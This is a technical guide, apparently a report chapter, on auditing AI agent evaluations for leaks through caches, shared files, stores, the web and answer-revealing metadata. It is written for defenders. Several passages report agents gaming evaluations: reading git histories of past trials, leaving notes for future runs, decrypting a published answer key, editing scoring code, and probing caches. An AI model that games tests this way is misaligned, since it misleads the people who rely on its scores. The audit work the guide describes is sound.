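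The fingerprint should include the machine's memory and processor limits, because these can change scores without any leak. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources. Microsoft (2026) describes an everyday case in which two colleagues run the same evaluation on their own machines and get different scores. An auditor comparing runs from two such machines could mistake the difference for a side channel.

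Fingerprints can't detect anything on the provider's side or a leak that was there from the start. Agents found official fixes in the version history of SWE-bench tasks. These fixes came with the repositories, so every starting fingerprint would have matched. Someone therefore has to search the starting environment for the target once, before the first run. If nobody did, old logs can still help. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that published SWE-bench logs let outsiders later assess how much that loophole had affected the leaderboard.

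### Asking the next call what it remembers

The recall test checks whether a canary placed in one call is available to the next. For example, the harness adds a random 16-character string to the solver's notes on 20 questions. It then sends the checker's call through the usual code, but asks the checker to list any text, codes or files it received before that message. In a second version, the harness puts the string in the checker's payload on one question and asks the checker about it on the next.

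If the code comes back, there is a leak, whatever route it took. The test is therefore good at finding leaks through provider-held conversations and account memory, which the payload log shows poorly or not at all. If the checker has a code tool, the request should also ask for a list of the files in its container.

Only the code counts as evidence, because models asked about earlier messages sometimes invent them, and an invented history won't contain the right 16 random characters. Green found that GPT and Claude models readily made up plausible system prompts when he pressed them for one.

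A denial is much weaker evidence, because a model can have the canary in its input and not repeat it. The test also replaces the checker's normal request, so it can't show whether leftover state affects ordinary verdicts.

### Running the questions in two orders

The last check can detect leftover state without the auditor having to guess where it is. The harness runs the same questions in two orders, and the auditor counts the verdicts that differ. If every call starts clean, a question's verdict doesn't depend on which questions came before it, so the two runs should differ by no more than the floor. The public answers have to stay fixed, because variation in the solver would otherwise swamp the comparison, and each question has to keep its identifiers when it moves.

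Suppose that, to save money, the harness in the example links each checker call to the previous one through `previous_response_id` and starts a new chain every 20 questions. The auditor has overlooked that field, and the rest of each payload looks clean.

1. Two runs in the original order give the same floor as before, 24 verdicts or 6%.
2. A third run uses a random order. It differs from the first in 52 verdicts, or 13%.
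3. The excess is 28 verdicts. If the two counts are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about $\sqrt{400 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 + 400 \times 0.13 \times 0.87} \approx 8$, so the excess is more than three standard errors and chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. To find the route, the auditor plots the reported input tokens against the position in the run. They climb from about 300 to nearly 7,000 over 20 questions, drop back to 300 and start climbing again.
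5. With the identifier removed, the auditor repeats all three runs. The floor is now 22 verdicts and the order comparison gives 25.

The original scores have to be discarded because the checker had other questions in its context for 380 of the 400 verdicts. The first floor was probably a little too high as well. Each chain included the checker's earlier verdicts, which varied between the two identical runs and would have caused some further disagreement later in the chain. State of this kind can partly mask its own effect by raising the floor, so a floor measured with a fresh session for every call is more reliable.

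An order test finds leaks between questions but misses leaks within one. The solver's call on question 17 comes just before the checker's call on question 17 in any order, so if the solver's notes reach the checker, they do so in both runs and the verdicts agree. The recall test and the payload comparison have to cover these leaks. The order test also misses any state left over from before the first run, since both orders start with it.

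### Prompt caching

Prompt caching keeps state between calls by design and is usually harmless. The provider saves the internal values a model computes for the tokens at the start of a prompt, called the prefix, and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI does this by default and Anthropic does it on request. Caching changes the price and speed, but the model still receives the same prompt and generates a new answer. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide states that the response is the same as it would be without the cache.

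Those two changes do reveal that somebody sent the same text recently. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They timed replies under two procedures, collecting 250 timings for each in random order so that heavy server load would affect both. In one, they sent a prompt and then a second prompt with the same prefix, which should get a fast reply if the provider caches prompts. In the other, they sent a prompt that the provider had never seen.

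They then compared the two sets of timings with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of replies under the first procedure that arrived within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the share under the second. The test looks for the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t\,[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)]$$

With 250 timings in each group and no caching, the probability of a gap of at least $d$ is roughly $e^{-250d^2}$. Gu and colleagues set the threshold at $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. This means that, at some moment, the percentage of expected hits that have arrived must exceed the percentage of misses by about 27 points. Gu and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests, because running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. False alarms were therefore very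 unlikely.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, the cache was shared between users, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had recently sent a given prompt. Because the test used a strict threshold and relied on timing, it missed the caching at DeepSeek, so a negative result doesn't show that a provider has no cache. The researchers reported their findings to the providers, and some made changes.

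The providers' documentation now describes narrower cache sharing. OpenAI no longer shares caches between organisations. Anthropic separates them by organisation and, on its own API, also by workspace, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud it separates them only by organisation. Microsoft, whose Azure service was among the seven, does not share them between Azure subscriptions. Anyone with two accounts could check the providers' descriptions by repeating the timing test.

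Within one organisation, auditors can still use cache hits to check for leftover state. OpenAI reports the number of cached tokens with each reply in `cached_tokens`, and Anthropic does so in `cache_read_input_tokens`. These counts are more reliable than timing. OpenAI's recent models only cache prompts of 1,024 tokens or more, so the cached count for the 300-token checker payloads in the example should always be zero. If a checker reply reports 4,000 cached tokens, the model received text that the harness did not put in the payload.

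A cache hit can also be a side channel if a call has a tool for sending API requests and reading the usage figures. If the judge's prompt has a long rubric followed by the question and the reference answer, an agent that knows the template could send one version of the prompt for each possible answer and see which gets a hit. OpenAI calls this cache-hit probing and suggests separate cache keys to prevent it, though giving agents credentials from another organisation is safer for an evaluation. OpenAI's cache can't be emptied by hand, but on GPT-5.6 and later an evaluator can switch caching off for a request by choosing explicit caching and marking nothing to cache.

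### Caches that return an old answer

A response cache is part of the harness and stores the model's complete answers. When a request is repeated, the harness returns the stored answer without calling the model. This saves money during development, but it can ruin an audit, because two runs that share a response cache are identical even if the model would have answered differently.

With a response cache on, the example's floor of 24 verdicts would drop to zero. An auditor should be suspicious of a zero floor from a commercial API. If verdicts change 6% of the time on average, the probability that all 400 match is at most $0.94^{400}$, or less than one in 50 billion. The false floor can make the audit overstate influence or miss it. If the cache expires before the third run, which uses the altered answer key, the 24 verdicts that change through ordinary variation would all be mistaken for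 influence. If it doesn't expire, the harness may return the old verdicts for the third run too, and the audit would measure zero influence even if there is a real leak through a file or a stored conversation.

A harness that caches answers reuses one when a new request matches an earlier one on a set of details called the key. By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, has caching off and keeps saved answers for a week once it is turned on. The key includes the generation settings, the tools and the epoch number, which identifies each repeat within a run. The model therefore answers each repeat separately, but someone who measures the noise floor by running the same evaluation twice in a week with the cache on gets the first run's answers again.

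Stale results are more likely when a cache's key leaves out the prompt. LMMs-Eval, a toolkit for testing models on images, video and audio, has had an optional cache whose key is just the task name and question number. An evaluator who removes a leak from the checker's prompt and reruns the evaluation would get the old, contaminated verdicts back and conclude that the leak had made no difference. The toolkit's newer cache, described in LMMs-Eval's *Response Cache*, rejects empty or malformed answers before saving them, but this check wouldn't catch a contaminated verdict that is well formed.

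Some tools reuse saved results by default. The commercial platform AI GO! reuses earlier task results unless the evaluator chooses the policy `update`, according to LatticeFlow's *Caching* page. Lighteval, an open-source evaluation toolkit, also saves predictions and reuses them when the same evaluation runs again, according to Hugging Face's *Caching System* page. Defaults and bugs change between versions, so the audit's records should include the version of the harness. For example, a recent fix to Inspect corrected a bug that made saved answers expire after a week even when evaluators had set them to be kept forever.

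For an audit, the evaluator should turn off response caching and delete any cached responses, which takes one command in Inspect (documented in UK AISI's *inspect cache*). The evaluator can then use the logs to check that no cached replies were used. The provider gives each real reply its own identifier, so 800 checker calls over two runs should have 800 different identifiers. If an identifier appears twice, the same reply was reused.

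## Checking files and stores that several runs share

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic described a side effect of testing Claude Opus 4.6 on it. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search query, with the query in the page's address. Agents working on the benchmark had sent queries to these sites, and later agents with the same question came across the resulting pages. One of them correctly concluded, "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle".

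The pages contained earlier agents' guesses but no answers. If a question describes an unnamed author and an old query includes a name, the next agent gets a candidate to check without having to find one. The guess may be wrong, and it is unclear whether the pages changed any scores. But every new run can add more pages, and the evaluator can't delete them from someone else's site. Anthropic found that blocking specific addresses was not enough.

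According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, Claude Opus 4.6 used unintended solutions on 0.87% of the questions when several agents worked together and on 0.24% when one worked alone. Those figures include two questions where it decrypted a published answer key. Anthropic has since lowered the model's scores by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Runs on a private network can also communicate through a shared service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared package service, a server that supplies software to other machines.

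One run's output can become another's input whenever the first can write to a place that the second can read, even if nobody planned it. Suppose the evaluator in the example gives the solver and the checker a Python tool for arithmetic, and both tools use the folder `/work` on the same machine. The solver saves its working for question 17 there. The checker lists the folder, opens the file and reads "torn between B and C, going with C". The checker's first payload was clean, but the forbidden text arrived later as a tool result. If nobody empties the folder, a checker run next week can read the file too.

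### Listing the stores

The audit starts with a list of every place that a call can write to and everyone who can read it. With a Python tool and a search tool added, the list for the example might look like this:

| Store | Who can write to it | Who can read it | What could reach the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working folder | Solver and checker | Solver and checker | The solver's notes |
| Package service or cache | Any call that installs software | Every later call on the network | Files that another call left there |
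| Vector database, which finds texts close in meaning to a query | The harness, which adds each finished question | The checker, through its search tool | The judge's explanations from an earlier run |
| Log folder | The harness | Any call whose container includes the folder | All 400 reference answers |
| The web | Any call that can load a page | Everyone | Earlier queries and published answer files |

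The auditor should make the list by trying to write to and read from every location from inside each call's container, because the configuration files show only the intended setup. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly points out that giving parallel evaluations separate task identifiers doesn't isolate them if their tools connect to the same network, service or workspace.

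Databases of reference material need particular attention. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists answers in the retrieval index as a risk for agents that work inside a company's own systems, where the open web is not the main concern. A team can accidentally cause this by indexing a whole project folder that includes the answer file.

Runs can share files through version control, which is easy to overlook. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), each run of a coding agent had its own working folder, but some of the folders shared the history of one git repository. A Codex run used that history to read the logs of an earlier study and the unfinished solution of a Claude run. Claude runs also twice saved notes addressed to "future runs on this repo" in the agent's long-term memory. The notes had no effect only because the harness never reused a folder path. The instructions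 had not explicitly forbidden any of this. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and repeated them with stricter isolation.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history of previous trials.

### Comparing contents before and after a run

The auditor can use the same fingerprints that show whether a container has been reset to find what a run leaves in stores outside the container. The auditor fingerprints every store on the list, runs one question with nothing else running, and fingerprints the stores again. Each new or changed item should be either an expected output or something that no other call can read.

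A harness can take the second fingerprint too early, because a tool may accept a write request and carry it out after the agent has stopped. If the harness cleans up immediately, the old value may reappear a moment later. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) tested this in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* They replayed fixed tool calls without a model, so that only the handling of the store could affect the results. Run A asked a local service to write a value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B then started, set the value it needed and was scored on what the service held.

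When both runs used the same stored value, A's write changed B's score in all 150 pairs with a delay. In the other 50 pairs, B's own set-up overwrote what A had written. The number of changed scores fell to 0 of 200 both when the service kept each run's values under separate names and when the harness waited for A's write to finish, restored the original value and checked it before starting B. These results show that a reset has to wait for unfinished operations, but the 75% doesn't indicate how often this happens in real evaluations, because Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves.

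Few published evaluations explain how they handle this. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten well-known agent benchmarks. Eight clearly described how they reset or deliberately keep state, but six gave no rule for operations still in progress when a run ends, and only three gave full evidence that their runs were separate. One person classified the documentation, and the developers may have undocumented safeguards.

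### Writing in one run and searching from another

A comparison of contents shows what a run left behind, but not whether another run can get at it. A canary can test that directly:

1. Run B searches every store on the list for the canaries before anyone has written them. It should find nothing.
2. Run A writes a different canary to each store, using the tools and permissions of the call it stands in for.
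3. Run B searches again while A is still running.
4. After A has ended and the harness has cleaned up, a new run C makes the same search.

If each store has a different canary, any string that comes back shows which route it took. If B finds a canary and C doesn't, the cleanup works but simultaneous runs are not isolated, which matters if the harness runs 20 questions at a time. A script should write and search for the canaries, because a model might not think to look in the right folder. The script must run inside the call's container, since a search from the evaluator's account would find files that the checker can't open.

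*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* reports a test of this kind on a public harness for coding agents. Three new markers passed intact from one container to another, although the two shared no folder. An attempt to read the file before it was sent had failed, which rules out a copy that was already there. The paper also reports that the scoring workspace of a second benchmark let one attempt overwrite another's results. For a set of simulated websites whose runs share accounts, it identifies a possible channel from the source code, which is weaker evidence than a successful marker transfer.

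Vector databases search by meaning, so they may not return a canary that is only a random string. The script can instead store an ordinary sentence on an unusual topic, such as "The lighthouse keeper's locker code is" followed by the string, and then search for lighthouse keepers.

Evaluators should not plant canaries on other people's websites, but they can search for distinctive phrases from the test questions before each round of runs and note any new pages. A general search engine is safer for this than the search boxes of individual shops, where their own query could become another permanent page.

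### Comparing isolated and shared runs

Canaries show that a route is open. To find out whether it affects scores, the auditor runs the evaluation once with an empty private store for every call and again with the usual shared stores. The harness should replay the saved public answers in both conditions.

Suppose the harness in the example writes each question's score to a results file in `/work`, where the checker can read it:

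| Run | Store | Correct verdicts out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private, empty for every call | 280 |
| 2 | Private, empty for every call | 278 |
| 3 | Shared, empty at the start | 281 |
| 4 | Shared, still holding the files from run 3 | 309 |

Run 3 looks fine because the results file contained nothing useful when each checker started. In run 4, some checkers found the previous run's scores. An auditor who stopped after one shared run would have declared the folder harmless, so the shared condition needs at least two consecutive runs.

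Between run 1 and run 4, 61 verdicts changed, 45 from incorrect to correct and 16 the other way. If the changes were random, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the net change would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{61} \approx 7.8$. The net gain of 29 is 3.7 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In this comparison, the solver doesn't run when the harness replays its answers, so its files are missing from the shared folder. To test whether the checker reads the solver's notes, the harness has to put those files back before each checker call.

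A difference can also arise without information passing between runs, because calls that share a machine compete for memory and processor time. If the shared runs score lower and no canary crossed between them, this competition is the more likely explanation.

Shared stores also affect how many independent results an evaluator can claim. Run 4 is not an independent repetition of run 3, so treating them as separate samples would make the result look more certain than it is. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend counting runs separately only after blocking every relevant route between them or showing that it has no effect. Otherwise, the analysis should model the connection or treat the connected runs as one unit. In their experiment, treating each pair of runs as one unit reduced 400 results to 200 but did not remove the exposures.

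### Recording what a run reads

Opening a file usually leaves its contents unchanged, so the fingerprints won't show that the checker read the answer key. To detect such reads, the harness has to log every file a call opens.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a file-access log for *RewardHackingAgents*, a test in which an agent edits code to improve a machine-learning model. The log records each read and write, the script that made it, and whether the file contains training, validation or test data or was planted to reveal the test labels. Reading test data or the planted file during training counts as leakage, and editing the code that computes the score counts as tampering.

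They ran the agents under four sets of access rules. A scripted attacker tried both violations in 120 runs per set of rules with each of two language models. Ordinary agents, whose prompt only asked them to improve the score, had 240 runs per set of rules with each model. The results were the same for both models:

| Access rules | Leakage by the scripted attacker | Tampering by the scripted attacker | Ordinary agents' runs with a violation that succeeded |
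|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score computed with a clean outside copy of the code | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one violation but not the other. Likewise, in the example, moving the judge's code out of the checker's reach doesn't hide the answer file. A control agent that made no edits caused no false alarms.

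The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so all their violations were tampering. This is only weakly reassuring, because the study used two small open models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model, and much stronger agents have since searched git histories and the web for answers. The 50% also combines two agent designs, and would be the same if one design edited the scoring code every time and the other never did.

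Both protections together added about 2% to the median running time for the control agent. For the ordinary agents, computing the score with a clean copy added 25–31%, whether or not the test data was also blocked. Blocking the test data alone added a few per cent.

The log works inside the Python process, so it can miss files that the agent opens by starting another program, a serious limitation that Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge. For example, a checker with a Python tool could run an ordinary command that prints a file. Logging at the operating-system level would catch those reads. Over 400 questions, the log should show the checker opening its own working files and the software it needs, and any other path requires an explanation.

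### When the agent and the grader share a file system

Many benchmarks run the agent and the grader in the same place, even though the grader needs the reference answer and the agent must not have it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for design flaws, and reported 219 flaws. In four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, a major flaw was that the agent and the grader were not properly separated. In two others, MLE-Bench and WebArena, the agent could reach the reference answers. The audit does not show that the agents behind published scores exploited these flaws.

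Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. They attribute the failed repairs to the benchmarks' original designs, because a small code change can't separate an agent from a grader that runs in the same process.

Their checklist for designers recommends running the grader outside the agent's container and keeping reference answers out of the agent's file system. The harness should copy the agent's work out of the container before inspecting it, and check that the scoring scripts are unchanged before running them. If the agent and grader must share an environment, operating-system permissions should control what each can read and write.

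Bercovich (2026), who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, explains in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that an agent can generally read anything a developer puts in the container at build time. Some benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, therefore copy in their test files just before the tests run. This keeps the agent from reading the files, but the tests still run in an environment that the agent could have changed.

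*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve agents, avoids both problems. While the agent works, its environment holds only part of the data, with none of the records used in the evaluation. The harness then stops the agent's container and starts a second environment that holds the full data. One task is an exception because its answers are totals computed from ordinary customer records. The agent may see those records, and the benchmark hides only the questions.

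### Agents that search the web

The web is the largest shared store, and an evaluator can control only the part that the agent's tools can reach. The main risk is external leakage, which Han, Mankikar and colleagues call search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*.

*Glasseek* measured this for five open-weight search agents under different evaluation harnesses. A run counted as leaked if a search for suspicious addresses and keywords flagged it and a language model confirmed that the retrieved text closely matched the question. The researchers then blocked known benchmark pages, filtered search queries and results, and restricted access to local files:

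| Agent | Share of runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

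The overall loss in accuracy is roughly the share of leaked runs multiplied by the fall in accuracy on those runs. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% of 45.1 points, or about 5 points. The leakage rate alone therefore doesn't predict the loss well. Apodex-mini leaked more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less accuracy, because it could answer most of the affected questions anyway.

Both the agent and the harness can vary between rows of the table, so it can't show which one caused a difference. The smaller rates also involve few questions, since 2.1% of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions would be about 27. Blocking may also remove legitimate sources along with the answers, which would make the leaks look more valuable than they were. In one case, the agent had found the right answer from independent sources before it opened a page with the benchmark's own answer.

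Some of the leaked pages came from other evaluations. One agent opened a public log of earlier test runs, which included a previous agent's final answer to the same question and whether it was correct. Another read a file on GitHub that recorded a different model's entire search for the answer. Evaluators publish such records so that others can check their work. NIST suggests releasing write-ups of solutions only on request, and the same arrangement would suit transcripts that contain answers.

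### Private stores, read-only folders and deletion

The most reliable fix is to give every call its own empty store. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, did this for 9,600 runs. Each run started in a new container with its own configuration folder, so conversations, cached context and file changes could not carry over. The researchers installed the needed software in advance and allowed network access only to the model provider.

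This takes time and computing power. If a container needs five seconds to start, the 800 solver and checker calls in the example add about 67 minutes of waiting, or just over three minutes when 20 run at once. Agents that install their own software add more. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), agents installed packages in 90 runs, and a later job in the same container could have inherited the packages and saved time. The researchers couldn't tell which jobs had shared a container because they hadn't logged the container identifiers. They found no sign that any agent had read another run's results, and they recommend a new sandbox for every run. Logging the identifier of each store adds almost no work and would have shown which jobs shared a container.

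A read-only folder avoids copying the reference material for each call, and no call can leave messages in it. A call can still read an answer that is already there, so someone has to check the contents first. *AppSci-Bench* removes the hidden parts of a task's specification, scans the rest for forbidden markers, and stops the run if it finds any. Some programs also fail when they can't write temporary files next to their data. If a checker scores badly because its software crashed, that is also a measurement error, so each call usually gets a small private scratch folder.

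Deletion suits stores that are impractical to duplicate, but it requires knowing everything that must be deleted. *AgenticECO* (2026), which tests agents on late changes to chip designs, removes git data, old sessions, local memories, plugins, the results tables from the paper and the output of previous methods. Deleting a file from a git repository isn't enough, because earlier versions stay in the history.

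Deletion also destroys evidence, so the harness should first copy the store to an archive that no call can read. The archive still won't show which run opened which file. In the first study of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, six runs shared one git history, and the researchers could not establish afterwards whether a later run had looked at an earlier one's work. They argue that this would not explain their main finding, but a log of file reads could have shown whether it happened.

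## Identifiers and API metadata that reveal the answer

The KDD Cup is a data-mining contest. In 2008 the entrants had to detect breast cancer from 117 measurements of each suspicious spot in a patient's images. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. In their winners' report, *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) describe how the patient numbers predicted the disease:

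| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

In the last group, all 18 patients with cancer and only 3 healthy patients had numbers up to 4,870,000. The more than 1,000 patients with higher numbers were all healthy. One of the contest's tasks was to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer disqualified the list. With the patient numbers, the team's models got to about 1,100 names before reaching a patient with cancer, whereas without them they typically reached one within about 200. The organisers later explained that they had combined cases from different periods to get more patients with cancer.

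Perlich and colleagues found the pattern by exploring the data. A decade later, language researchers turned the same idea into a routine test: withhold the information needed for a task and measure how well a model still does. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset with three possible labels, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The same method beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets, and on one of them it beat the best published system. Tsuchiya and a group led by Gururangan reported similar results the same year. Researchers still use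 such baselines, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

A metadata-only baseline tests whether a model or classifier can predict the target from only the identifiers and metadata around a call.

### How neutral labels come to carry the answer

A label can leak when the person who assigned it knew the answer, or when it depends on something related to the answer.

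**Sample numbers and codes.** If someone builds a dataset by writing all the questions with one answer before moving to the next, and numbers them in that order, the numbers reveal the answers. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) describe a more direct leak in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*. They tested whether language models can find faults in written descriptions of database code. During the study, they discovered that each faulty record's identifier contained the exact type of fault, and that the identifiers of faultless records contained a marker for "clean".

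UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* suggests putting a question's category in its identifier to make the identifier easier to read. This is harmless if the category is "chemistry", but it reveals the answer if the categories are "harmful" and "benign" and the model has to tell them apart.

**File and run names.** The name of an attached diagram, such as `C_017.png`, may reveal the answer, and so may a folder name in a tool's output, such as `planted_errors`.

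If the evaluator in the example uses a small model to supply more wrong answers for the checker to catch, a line such as "answer by" followed by the model's name is almost enough to identify an answer as wrong. Even if every model is sometimes wrong, a checker may be more likely to accept an answer labelled with a well-known name. If a router (software that picks a model for each request) chose the solver, the name also depends on the question and can reveal something about it. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) studies this as a privacy problem. Its medical results are exploratory because the models that labelled the medical requests failed the study's own quality checks.

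**Timestamps.** If someone reruns only the questions that the solver got wrong the first time, the later timestamps mark the hard questions.

Language models can make heavy use of metadata that reveals the answer. *ACTS* (2026) tested whether they could identify which of seven ciphers produced a text. They were right 71.7% of the time with metadata and 30.8% without it. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

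### What comes back with a reply

A model API returns the reply's text inside a larger object. These are some of the fields in the documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic, with what each could tell the checker if the harness forwarded the solver's whole reply:

| Field | Contents | What the checker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | The provider's identifier for the reply | Little by itself, though it can reopen a stored conversation |
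| `created` | The time of the reply | The question's place in the run, or that it was a rerun |
| `model` | The model that replied | Which of several solvers wrote the answer |
| `finish_reason` or `stop_reason` | Why the model stopped | That the solver ran out of tokens, so its answer may be incomplete |
| `usage` | Token counts, sometimes with a separate count for reasoning | How long the solver's private notes were |
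| `service_tier` | The type of processing | Which questions ran in a separate job |
| `system_fingerprint` | The configuration of the provider's servers | Roughly when the solver ran, if the configuration changed |
| `custom_id` (in Anthropic's batches) | A code that the developer chose | Anything that the developer put in it |

Anthropic requires a unique `custom_id` for each request in a batch because results may come back out of order. The dataset's question code is a natural choice, but if that code contains the answer, the `custom_id` will too.

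Token counts can reveal the answer through length, even though they look like the most harmless metadata. Grynets and colleagues compared three language-model judges with a rule that called any description below a certain length faulty. The rule used one threshold per type of test, fitted on half of the data. On the other half, 247 records, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and clean records) was 0.88. The judges, which read both the code and the description, scored 0.81 to 0.89, and statistical tests found no significant difference between any judge and the rule. Length worked so well because many of the faults were missing information, which made the descriptions shorter.

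In the example, a checker could make a similar inference from the number of reasoning tokens the solver used. If the solver used 900 tokens on most questions and 9,000 on this one, it was probably unsure. The count therefore reveals some of the same doubts as the forbidden notes.

Forwarding a whole object takes only a small slip. This Python line builds a checker prompt that looks reasonable:

```python
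prompt = f"Question: {record}\nAnswer: {reply}"
```

Python turns both objects into text with all their fields. The checker gets the question's full database record, including the reference answer, and the solver's reply with its finish reason and token counts. The line should name the fields it needs:

```python
prompt = (
    f"Question: {record['question']}\n{record['options']}\n"
    f"Answer: {reply.choices[0].message.content}"
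)
```

The mistake is visible in the payload log, and a search for the reference answer should find that part of the mistake. A search for the solver's notes would not flag `finish_reason`, because that field contains none of their text, so the auditor also has to compare each payload with the list of permitted items.

Metadata can also cross from one request to another. HTTP headers are settings sent with a request, and some of them switch on a provider's experimental features. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect began putting requests with different headers into separate batches in October 2026, so that one request's headers no longer apply to others. An audit of older batch runs should check whether the solver and checker shared headers this way.

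### What common harnesses let each step see

Inspect builds an evaluation from steps that it calls solvers, a name unrelated to the solver in the example. According to UK AISI's *Solvers*, each step receives an object with the conversation, the sample's identifier and metadata, the name of the model under test, and the target, so any step can read the reference answer. The page includes an example step that compares the model's output with the target, because some evaluations need to score an answer partway through.

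Reading the target in code doesn't send it to a model, but four of Inspect's built-in steps can send metadata. `prompt_template()`, `system_message()`, `user_message()` and `self_critique()` automatically fill any placeholder in a template with the metadata field of the same name. If the metadata includes the forbidden difficulty rating, which derives from the reference answers, a checker template sends the rating to the model only when the template contains `{difficulty}`. The best-practice guide recommends storing dataset fields in the metadata for debugging, so a template's author can usually insert many fields.

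UK AISI's *Custom Agents* says that an Inspect agent's state consists of only the conversation and the last reply. This narrower state makes an agent a safer basis for the checker, provided it starts with an empty conversation. However, the agent can still use a store that the sample's other steps can read and write.

Ready-made graders need more care because they are built to compare an answer with the reference. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that the grader's template receives the target as `{criterion}` and can also use all the sample's metadata fields. This suits the judge in the example, but an evaluator might well adapt the same grader as the checker, since it already reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict. With the default template, that checker would have the reference answer on every question.

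Other frameworks have similar defaults:

- AG2, a framework for building agents, shows its judges the reference answer unless the developer sets `include_reference=False`. Its documentation recommends that setting for judges of whether an answer follows from the agent's sources, because a judge with the reference could reward an answer just for matching it.
- NVIDIA's *Templating for Tasks* makes every column of the dataset available to a prompt template under its own name, so `{{item.answer}}` is as easy to write as `{{item.question}}`.

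An auditor can check all of these by listing the placeholders in every template and looking each one up in the information policy. The check is worth repeating after an upgrade because the defaults may change.

### Guessing the answer from metadata alone

An earlier step of the audit rebuilds the checker's payloads with an altered answer key and looks for differences. That comparison can't detect an answer in an identifier. If a question's code is "q017-3" and the 3 gives the answer, the code stays the same when the key changes, because somebody wrote it when they made the dataset. The metadata-only baseline can detect the leak.

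The auditor first collects everything that reaches the checker except its instructions, the question, the options and the public answer. This may include question codes, file names, timestamps and response fields. A guesser gets only these items and picks A, B, C or D for each question.

Using two guessers is best because they find different leaks. A language model that sees one question at a time may interpret "q017-3" immediately, but it cannot detect that patient numbers under 20,000 often mean cancer. A small classifier, such as a decision tree, can learn that from examples, using simple features of the metadata such as each code's numerical value, last character and length. To keep the classifier from memorising answers, the auditor divides the 400 questions into five groups and predicts the answers in each group with a classifier trained on the other four.

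Suppose the classifier guesses 148 of the 400 answers correctly, or 37%. Each letter is correct for 100 questions, so the chance rate is 25%. The standard deviation of a score obtained by chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The result is 12 points above chance, about 5.5 standard deviations, and the probability of doing so well by luck is less than one in a million. The identifiers leak.

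The same figures give a rough estimate of the leak's size. If the identifiers reveal the answer on a share $k$ of the questions and the classifier guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + 0.25(1-k)$. A score of 0.37 gives $k = 0.16$, or 64 questions. The auditor finds that questions 1 to 64 came from an older file sorted by correct letter, with 16 questions for each letter. A classifier that learned this pattern would get all 64 right and, on average, 84 of the other 336.

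When the cause is harder to see, a statistic that Poliak and colleagues used for words also works for pieces of identifiers. For each piece $w$ and answer $l$, the auditor computes

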